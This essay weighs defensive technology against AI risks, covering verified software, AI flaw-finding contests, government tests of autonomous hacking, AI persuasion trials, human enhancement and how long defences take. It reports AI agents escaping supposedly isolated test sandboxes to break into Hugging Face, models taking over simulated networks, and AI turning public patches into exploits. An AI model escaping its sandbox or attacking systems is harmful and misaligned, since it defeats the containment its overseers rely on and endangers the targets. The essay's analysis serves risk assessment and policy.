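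Larger projects have failed in similar ways. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions, and its developers proved that the translation preserves the code's meaning. In 2011, researchers found that it could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the processor's instruction format only had room for numbers between −32,768 and 32,767. The proof didn't rule out this error because its mathematical model of the processor omitted the limit. Still, the same researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no errors in its verified middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had some.

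Engineers often leave part of a system unverified because verifying the rest is already difficult. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that a supposedly verified encryption library produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different kinds of computer. The error was in a section whose proof nobody had completed. Lean (2026), slides from the project that develops the Lean language, acknowledges that one standard method, which turns a program and its specification into a list of statements to prove, has not yet scaled in tools like Lean.

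### The case that defenders will win in the long run

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin claims that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. He accepts that an attacker who had the only superhuman flaw-finder would do a lot of damage at first. But if everyone has such tools, developers can run them on each new version and fix the flaws they find before releasing it. This corresponds to the case in the 100-flaw example where both sides find nearly every flaw. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has likewise argued that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders will soon be able to find them all.

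Buterin supports his claim with a chart that shows errors per thousand lines of code falling in projects that use the best security techniques. He took the figures from a survey by an AI research tool, so the chart is weak evidence. Competitions and trials provide better evidence.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams searched widely used open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted flaws modelled on real ones, and a system scored points for proving that a flaw existed and for repairing it. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. DARPA gives the shares as 86 and 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier, and the average cost per completed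 task as about $152. Those shares assume 63 planted flaws, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counted 70, which lowers them to 77 and 61 per cent. The presentation put the average time to a repair at 45 minutes.

The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 12 of them, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition's code and records. DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million in prizes to use their systems on other important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found 83 more flaws by the time the offer ended in March 2026.

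Finding flaws was easier than repairing them. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws and proof that each one existed. The agents' repairs often passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 38 per cent of one agent's passing repairs and 46 per cent of the other's. Some repairs stopped an endless loop by limiting repetitions without fixing the cause. Others broke a feature that the tests didn't cover or introduced a new flaw. Both agents ran on a model from early 2025, so current failure rates may be much lower. The underlying problem is still a missing specification, because the tests cover only part of what the program should do.

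Defenders have since tried stronger models on systems in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks searching for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes one weakness that involved five separate steps and would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. A model found it for less than £150 in computing charges, and AISI fixed it. But when models only read the source code, many of the problems they labelled serious were harmless or deliberate. Checking them took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this method was the most labour-intensive.

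### The case against

An intruder with the same access could have found that five-step weakness for the same £150. One basic commercial alarm system detected none of the models' activity, although a more advanced one flagged some of it. The defender had the advantage because it looked first and had engineers who could fix the weakness.

AISI has also measured how well models attack. It built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully control. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A few weeks later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had previously solved,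 in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports the later results, also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further in the simulated networks when they had more computing power, with no sign of a limit.

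The simulated networks were small and had no defenders. The models started with some access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results show that models can take over a badly protected network, like those of many small organisations, but not whether they could take over a well-protected one.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part. One incident doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed, but it is direct evidence against relying on isolation alone. The sandbox that isolates an agent is also software, which people have to design and set up correctly.

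Buterin's long-run claim could still hold despite all of this, because he calls AI flaw-finding a serious but temporary problem. He also applies the claim mainly to the secure core, which engineers can keep small enough to verify. He expects ordinary programs to keep their flaws, because companies tend to use better tools to write more software instead of safer software. If flaws per thousand lines fell by half while the amount of code tripled, total flaws would rise by 50 per cent.

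That forecast is plausible for new software from well-funded developers, but much less convincing for water companies and hospitals that run old equipment and can't afford a security team. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that American critical infrastructure covers sixteen sectors, largely managed at the state and local level, and that this variety makes it hard to protect them all well. Formally verifying the next generation of control systems won't protect a pump that runs code from 2005. Even if AI favours defence in the long run, that advantage could arrive after the most dangerous period.

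### Labels, notes and assistants

Defences for public information are meant to help people judge what they read and see. One of them, content provenance, uses digital signatures, a method taken from software security. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a picture came from and how it has been edited, and any later alteration makes the signature invalid. This is good protection against forged pictures falsely attributed to a particular news agency. It does little about a genuine picture with a false caption, and a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake, because taking a screenshot removes the record.

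Some governments and companies also want labels on anything that AI produces. There is little evidence that readers discount a message when they know a machine wrote it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

Crowd-sourced notes add corrections or missing context to public posts. On the social network X, users write and rate the notes, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Researchers who followed about 40,000 posts estimated that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, but by only 11 per cent over a post's whole life, because most sharing happened before the note appeared. AI could help people write notes sooner. But notes depend on other people seeing and disputing a claim, so they can't correct what a chatbot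 tells one person in private.

Personal assistants could reach those conversations. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes AI models that run on a person's own device, work only for that person and warn about manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages for suspicious links and known rumours. He imagines a superintelligent persuader facing a person who has a slightly less intelligent assistant to analyse its arguments. He admits that universal adoption would be very difficult, but suggests it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and other decision-makers. He cites no trial in which an assistant protected anyone from a skilled AI persuader. Ensuring that the assistant itself is honest would also require AI safety work.

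### How persuasive AI has become

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the threat, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best.

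| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
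| Returning elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with access to the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual was estimated to be as persuasive as the average AI. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI model gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

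The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

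A messaging service could therefore weaken AI persuaders by limiting the length and speed of messages, without changing the AI. But the restricted AI still matched some of the world's best debaters, and it could hold a million conversations at once. A campaign that runs its own chatbot could also ignore the limits.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and in the charity experiment neither the AI models nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers, and it is hard to get an uninterested voter to discuss policy with a stranger for 14 minutes. These effects are far weaker than the irresistible persuasion that some scenarios describe. A temporary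 change could still decide a close election if it came in the final week, and a chatbot that someone consults every day can renew its influence.

### Why beliefs are harder to protect than code

A proof checker can reject bad code because somebody has written down what the code should do. Buterin points out that even "provably correct" software only meets its written specification, which may not match what people wanted. For many parts of a computer, the specification can come close enough. Almost everyone agrees that a stranger shouldn't be able to read a patient's records, and engineers can express much of that requirement as a theorem about the software.

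Nobody can write a comparable specification for what a citizen should believe about immigration or taxes. Two people can know the same facts and disagree because they want different things. Fact-checking helps, but a persuader can mislead by carefully selecting true facts. A tool that blocked "manipulation" would need a definition of it, and whoever wrote the definition would gain influence over public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about the companies that build persuasive models, which could decide which positions their models argue for.

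In these experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, whereas a proof checker rejects a false proof however long or fluent it is. AI models can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and other experiments have shown that they can also talk people into them.

Some information problems resemble software problems because they have definite answers. For example, a digital signature can show whether a message really came from a bank. An organisation can also block a harmful action even when someone has been deceived. If a company's payment system requires two people to approve a large transfer, a fraudster who convinces only one of them gets nothing. This approach can't protect an election from deception, because an election is meant to reflect what voters believe.

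## Biotechnology and implants that enhance human minds

A more ambitious proposal than fact-checks and personal assistants is to enhance people's minds with biotechnology or implants, so that they understand AI better and make better decisions about it. This hardly counts as a defence under the test that separates defensive technology from AI safety work, because a cleverer population has no extra protection against a virus or a runaway AI that already exists. Any benefit to AI safety would be indirect, through better research and better decisions.

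### Who wants smarter people, and why

Its best-known supporters are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who explain the idea in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims people intend, is solvable but beyond today's researchers. They compare these researchers to alchemists who couldn't tell real knowledge from an exciting illusion. They also reject leaving the problem to AI, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They argue that people somewhat smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves, and would still have ordinary human feelings.

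Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the leading AI companies first. Enhanced researchers would then need years or decades, and could not win a race against companies building AI at full speed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to promote the genetic engineering of embryos, holds a similar view. The project's funding appeal on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, describes delay as the only hope until people can solve alignment. The plan has attracted some of the billionaires who financed the AI boom, according to Mother Jones (2026). But the people who expect most from enhancement also want some of the strictest limits on AI, so their case does not support the strong form of the claim.

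### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. It can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of small genetic effects to predict a trait. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. Companies already sell this service, and Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, call it dangerously underregulated.

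The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

*i*(*n*) × *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among the embryos, and *i*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos lies above the average. For ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that *s* was 7.5 IQ points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports their result, a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten, and likens it to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

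No score available in 2014 could predict intelligence that well. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early scores also picked up genes that were merely common in well-off groups. A fair test therefore compares siblings. One of the strongest recent scores correlated at about 0.36 with reasoning ability in a test on 4,642 pairs of British siblings. The variance in scores among embryos from the same parents is about half that in the general population. That makes *s* about 15 × 0.36 / √2, or 3.8 points.

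| Embryos to choose from | Gain if *s* is 7.5, as in 2014 | Gain with the recent score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 9.4 points |

The British test took only a few minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises the estimated gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 7.4 points. But the company that sells the score keeps its formula secret, so outsiders cannot verify its accuracy. Supporters and sceptics still roughly agree on the size of the effect. *How to Make Superbabies*, which favours genetic enhancement, gives 6 points for ten embryos and only 11.5 for 200. The sceptical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also gives about 6, and notes that a person's results typically differ by 8 points between two sittings of the same test.

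Real patients would gain less, because many embryos don't survive freezing, implantation or pregnancy. In the statistical analysis *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the best scores of 2016 could add about 3 points, but that the gain in two groups of actual patients would be only 0.4 to 0.7 points. If the same proportion were lost today, a gain of 6 points would shrink to about 1.

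Even a small average gain in IQ can produce many more people with very high scores if enough people receive it. About 1,350 people in a million have an IQ above 145. If a million children each gained 6 points, that number would rise to about 4,660. This would mean more very able scientists, but it wouldn't produce the people smarter than Einstein whom Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Stronger genetic methods

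Larger gains would require repeated selection or editing. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. The gains would add up over several generations without anyone being born in between. Shulman and Bostrom thought selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes. Gwern puts repeated selection more than ten years away and thinks it might not be feasible for decades, since nobody can yet take human cells reliably through the whole cycle. The children might also have little genetic connection to the couple who raise them.

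Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the child can pass the changes on. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point (an invented figure), a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits, and current methods can safely make only a few different edits. Scientists would also need to know which variants cause the effect. A polygenic score can use a marker that people tend to inherit together with the real cause, but editing the marker would achieve nothing. Developed countries ban or tightly restrict embryo editing.

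### Implants

A brain-computer interface records signals from nerve cells, and software turns them into words or commands. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman with the paralysing disease ALS could produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, although about one word in four was wrong. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5 per cent accuracy at about 32 words a minute for a man with the same disease. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported that its first patient controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, slightly slower than a healthy person with a mouse and well below the roughly 39 bits per second that speech carries.

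These results are impressive for people who have lost the ability to speak or move. But the implants restore communication, and none of these trials showed that an implant could make a healthy person think better. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that implants were unlikely to do so. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his argument that surgery is risky and that people already have good ways of taking in information. The eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, so the slow part is making sense of them.

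Implants, drugs or gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *FAQ*, a 2026 essay that defends genetic enhancement against the objection that AI will come too soon, expects adult methods to take decades to develop without an enormous research programme. Researchers can learn which genes matter by studying people already alive, but they have no comparable evidence on how to improve an adult brain. Each experiment might take a year or more, and adult brains are less flexible. The author says this could easily be wrong. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of enhancement projects for donors, acknowledges that genetic methods cannot help anyone now alive and are harder to improve by trial and error.

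### A child conceived in 2027

A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047 or 2048. A commenter on the essay *New cause area* estimates that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, or until as late as 2053. Repeated selection would take longer: if it became usable in 2037, the first children would reach working age around 2058.

Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, range from a few years to many decades. In *d/acc*, Buterin describes critics who in early 2025 expected AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that. *FAQ* answers an objection that assumes AGI will arrive in a decade or two. Benson-Tilsen is much less certain, and Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20 per cent.

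One way to compare these views is to assume that, starting in 2027, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived.

| Chance of AGI each year | Year by which AGI is as likely as not | Chance of no AGI before 2048 | Chance of no AGI before 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2030 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2033 | 11% | 4% |
| 5% | 2040 | 34% | 20% |
| 1% | 2090s | 81% | 73% |

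Children conceived in 2027 could therefore matter if the yearly chance is around 5 per cent or lower, but would almost certainly be too late if it is 20 per cent. The method available in time for those children adds a few IQ points at best. Even *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* accepts that stronger methods may take longer to develop than AGI.

*FAQ* calls genetic enhancement "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but argues that it is still worth speeding up. If enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years, extra funding might bring this forward to 40. The chance that AGI arrives during the ten years saved is about 5 per cent if its yearly chance is 5 per cent, and about 1 per cent if its yearly chance is 10 per cent. The essay counts these figures as reductions in existential risk, which assumes that AGI would otherwise cause a catastrophe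 and that the enhanced generation would certainly prevent one. If these assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the benefit would be a quarter of the stated figures.

A halt to AI development would make much more difference. If governments stopped all progress towards AGI for ten years from 2027, and the yearly chance of AGI then returned to 10 per cent, the chance of reaching 2048 without AGI would rise from 11 to 31 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that enhancement needs a halt first. Supporters of enhancement can fairly reply that governments may not be able to maintain a halt forever, so the time it provides has to be put to use.

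### Merging people with AI

Buterin hopes that people can keep up with AI by merging with it. In *d/acc*, he proposes that developers build AI as tools for now instead of highly autonomous agents. Virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals and brain-computer interfaces would then shorten the feedback loop between people and AI, until any superintelligence was a "tightly coupled combination of machines and us". Closer contact makes sense because an AI that keeps responding to what its user wants has less opportunity to pursue something else, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants to do harm.

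The human part may not stay in control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI takes 1,000 important steps an hour and the person can properly consider 20. The person directly controls 2 per cent of the steps, and probably relies on the AI to choose which 20 to show. A faster implant could deliver all 1,000 to the brain, but the person would not judge them any faster.

The person could still set the overall goal and stop the system when it went wrong. That would be real control if the AI reported honestly and obeyed the order to stop, but ensuring that it does both is AI safety work. People can also set a goal or press a stop button by hand, without an implant. An implant that sends signals into the brain might give a hacker or a manipulative AI a new way to influence its owner.

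Competition would make the arrangement hard to maintain. A company whose AI waits for human judgement will often be slower than one whose AI doesn't, and institutions already have financial reasons to hand decisions to AI. AI companies are also building autonomous agents, including those that broke into Hugging Face, so developers are not following the first step of Buterin's plan. Merging could give people better tools, but it does not yet offer a way to control an AI that thinks much faster than they do.

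### Safety, access and judgement

Selection is the safest of the genetic methods, because it adds no new mutations and the parents might have had the same child anyway. Among more than 5,000 American children of European ancestry, higher scores for cognitive ability were associated with slightly fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and with no increase in autistic traits. This is reassuring about small gains, but it is little evidence about people far outside the normal range. A mistake in an edited embryo could also pass to later generations.

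Access would be unequal at first. IVF is expensive and unpleasant, and polygenic scores work best for people of European ancestry, who provide most of the data. In the same American research project, the association between the score and cognitive ability was about two-thirds as strong among African Americans as among people of European ancestry. Gwern expects that if scientists could produce hundreds of embryos for each couple, and only current IVF patients used the method, those patients' children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. Supporters answer that the same technology would find a mass market because parents want to prevent disease. Prices might then fall, but the first enhanced adults would still be years ahead.

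Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a small enhanced group seizing power. They suggest starting with people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution. This seems to suit adult enhancement much better than embryo enhancement, since embryos have no record of altruism.

Enhanced researchers might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) raised this possibility and left open whether repeated selection would help or hurt. It noted that safety research is harder to divide among many teams than capabilities research, so extra talent might advance capabilities more than safety. The blogger tsvibt (2025) considers the same objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1* but still thinks enhancement helps. Supporters believe alignment depends more on rare insight than on the number of researchers, so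 exceptional people would be especially valuable to safety. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. If AI development were halted first, enhanced people would have fewer capabilities projects to join, so this objection too would be weakest in that case.

The hope that smarter people would make wiser decisions is harder to defend. Von Neumann, one of the people Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. *FAQ* concedes that wisdom, sanity and philosophical insight are probably harder to increase than intelligence. It proposes enhancing so many people that some will have those qualities by chance. If one enhanced person in a hundred had them, enhancing 10,000 people would produce a hundred good candidates for the work. But the other 9,900 would be just as clever, and governments and companies would have to recognise the right hundred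 and listen to them.

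## Whether defences arrive in time

A software patch or a new vaccine takes far less time to develop than a generation of cleverer researchers takes to raise, but it is also needed much sooner. A defence against misuse has to be in place before people who want to cause harm get AI capable of helping them. They usually get it later than the leading company that first builds it, because the company keeps its newest models on its own computers and can monitor how customers use them.

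### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner calls this interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. While it lasts, defenders can study the leading models, see what attackers will soon be able to do, and prepare.

The buffer ends because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She imagines a world in which atomic bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore favours delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities for a limited time and using that time to build defences.

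Open-weight models are a convenient marker for the end of the buffer, since anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Researchers measure the lag by taking a new open model and checking how much earlier the best closed models performed equally well. *Open-weight models* collects several estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. AISI published its first figures for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch's Alexander Barry followed with *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

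| Date | Source | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

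Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, did so in 56. The lag on that test was only about four months, although Barry's broader comparison puts GLM-5.3 further behind. The general lag may also have changed since May, because *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a new record for a closed model in November. AISI warns against applying its hacking figures to other abilities, so they may be a poor guide to biology.

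Defenders can have more time than the lag alone. Toner counts the buffer from the moment when people can clearly forecast a capability, and attackers need time to prepare after they get it. A defence therefore arrives in time if

invention + production + adoption < early warning + open-model lag + attackers' preparation,

where each term is a length of time. The right-hand side shrinks if somebody steals a closed model, gets round its safeguards, or finds a technique that makes existing open models much more capable.

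None of this gives defenders time to prepare for loss of control. A runaway AI would probably be a developer's newest model, so the danger would begin before any open copy existed, and only defences already in place would help. Toner says her argument does not cover this case and that she is much less hopeful about adapting to it.

Another buffer has already begun for hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network that was much better protected than AISI's earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took control of it in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so for $168. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if open models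 lag by four to seven months, a comparable one would be available online between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### How long defences take

Someone has to invent and test a defence and produce enough of it, and the people at risk have to adopt it. Three well-documented cases show how much the share of time each step takes can vary.

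| Defence | Invention and testing | Production | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's repair for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack | Finished by 14 March 2017 | Almost instant, since software costs nothing to copy | Still incomplete 59 days later, when the attack began |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 326 days from the published genetic sequence to Britain's first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine | Started during the trials | About 11 more months until half the world's people had received a dose |
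| Cleaner air in American schools | Finished decades before 2020 | Equipment already on sale | 38.5 per cent of schools had replaced or upgraded their ventilation systems after two years of the pandemic |

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In late June 2017, 105 days after Microsoft released a patch, the NotPetya attack used the same Windows flaw and still infected many unprotected machines. The delay was entirely in installing the patch. Hospitals had old equipment that nobody wanted to restart or that no longer ran supported software.

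Browsers do much better because they mostly update themselves. Anthropic reported that after one of its models found 22 flaws in Firefox in February 2026, Mozilla sent repairs to hundreds of millions of users in the browser's next version. But Firefox's source code is public, so a repair can become visible before the updated browser reaches users, and a skilled reader can work backwards from the repair to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 did this for six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A user could lose files and saved passwords just by opening a malicious web page.

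Some people don't install an update even after it is available. Mozilla explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that this is why it normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months. Updates are easy to miss. A reader commenting under the blog post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) realised on 29 April that a phone had been missing an update dated 15 April. The update notes read only "Behind-the-scenes updates to keep your browsing steady, smooth, and responsive."

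Testing was the slow part of developing COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled its design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but trials, manufacturing and review took up nearly all of the next eleven months. Delivery then took about as long again and was very uneven. At the start of 2022, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having a vaccine authorised and ready for production at scale within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. That would save more than seven months. If delivery then went no faster than in 2021, half the world would still wait about 14 months from when the threat was identified. Even a successful 100-day programme would have been too slow for Omicron, which infected a quarter of Americans in its first hundred days.

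Work on a vaccine for a new pathogen can't start until somebody has found the pathogen, so the adaptation buffer is useful mainly for preparation. Governments can pay for spare factory capacity, arrange trials in advance and test vaccines that cover whole virus families. A few months is enough time to sign contracts for this work but not to finish it.

School buildings are the slowest case, although Congress had provided money that schools could spend on ventilation. Most schools chose cheaper measures, such as opening windows or moving activities outdoors. Only 28 per cent used portable high-efficiency filters in classrooms, even though these filters need no building work.

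Faster invention by AI would therefore have done little for schools or for the victims of WannaCry. It would help more with diseases that lack a good vaccine design and with undiscovered software flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports one critic's observation that ransomware criminals can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

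### Why people build too few defences

Safety is a public good, as Nielsen points out, so whoever pays for a defence usually gets only part of the benefit. For example, a landlord could install better ventilation for $10,000. The tenants, their colleagues and their families would gain $30,000 in better health, but rents would rise by only $4,000, so the landlord would have no financial reason to do the work. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale when most of the people a vaccine factory would protect live abroad.

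Successful defences are also hard to notice. Before 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars making sure that computers wouldn't confuse 2000 with 1900. When very little went wrong, many people concluded that the money had been wasted. In *d/acc*, Buterin describes how some schemes for funding public goods became popularity contests, which favoured programs that people use directly over the obscure components those programs depend on. This is a related difficulty for defences, which are often obscure components.

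As threats get larger, people's spending seems to fall further behind. Buterin cites a study in which people offered roughly $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Preventing a pandemic a hundred times worse than COVID-19 would be a hundred times more important, but probably wouldn't attract a hundred times the budget. Memories of past disasters also fade. The United States handed out tens of millions of respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

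Yudkowsky has argued more broadly that people did not build defences beforehand against the harms that have already happened. COVID-19 supports his argument, because no coronavirus vaccine for people was on the market in 2020, even though two other dangerous coronaviruses had appeared in 2002 and 2012. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate adaptation with the falls in smoking and in pedestrian accidents in Britain, but even these successes came after decades of deaths.

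Looking only at harms that happened makes the record of defences look worse than it is, because a successful defence leaves no harm to count. A fairer test would look at threats that experts had warned about, whether or not they caused harm. Defences against some of these threats have gone well. Programmers fixed the Year 2000 date problem in time. NASA has found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and in 2022 it tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a small one. Governments are replacing encryption before a quantum computer can break it. Even the COVID-19 vaccines relied on years of earlier research into coronavirus proteins, so part of that defence was ready in advance.

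These successes had unusual advantages. The date problem had an indisputable deadline, and each company stood to lose its own records and customers. One agency can search for asteroids without asking the public to do anything. An engineered pandemic has no known date, and protecting against one requires millions of building owners, patients and local officials to act. Yudkowsky's point is too sweeping as a general rule, but it fits engineered pandemics fairly well.

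### If there are only a few years

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from AI safety researchers. They argued that better defences would be a fine plan if powerful AI were fifty years away, but that with AGI perhaps three years away, people would also have to slow down dangerous technologies. The criticism is strong, because refitting schools took longer than two years even with public money available.

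Buterin's first answer is legal liability. He would make users of AI pay for the damage they cause, along with the companies that develop or offer it, since many users could not afford the bill. He also suggests liability for anyone whose equipment an AI takes over and uses to do catastrophic harm. This is a clever response to the problem of shared benefits, because a cloud company with weak security endangers many strangers, and liability would make it pay for their losses. However, no company can pay for a catastrophe that kills millions, so liability can't reflect the full harm. Buterin also thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of a disastrous superintelligence, and governments tend to exempt them from such rules.

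If liability proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would contain a component that shuts them down unless it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or none, so nobody could secretly exempt a favoured company or army. Laptops and other consumer devices would keep working.

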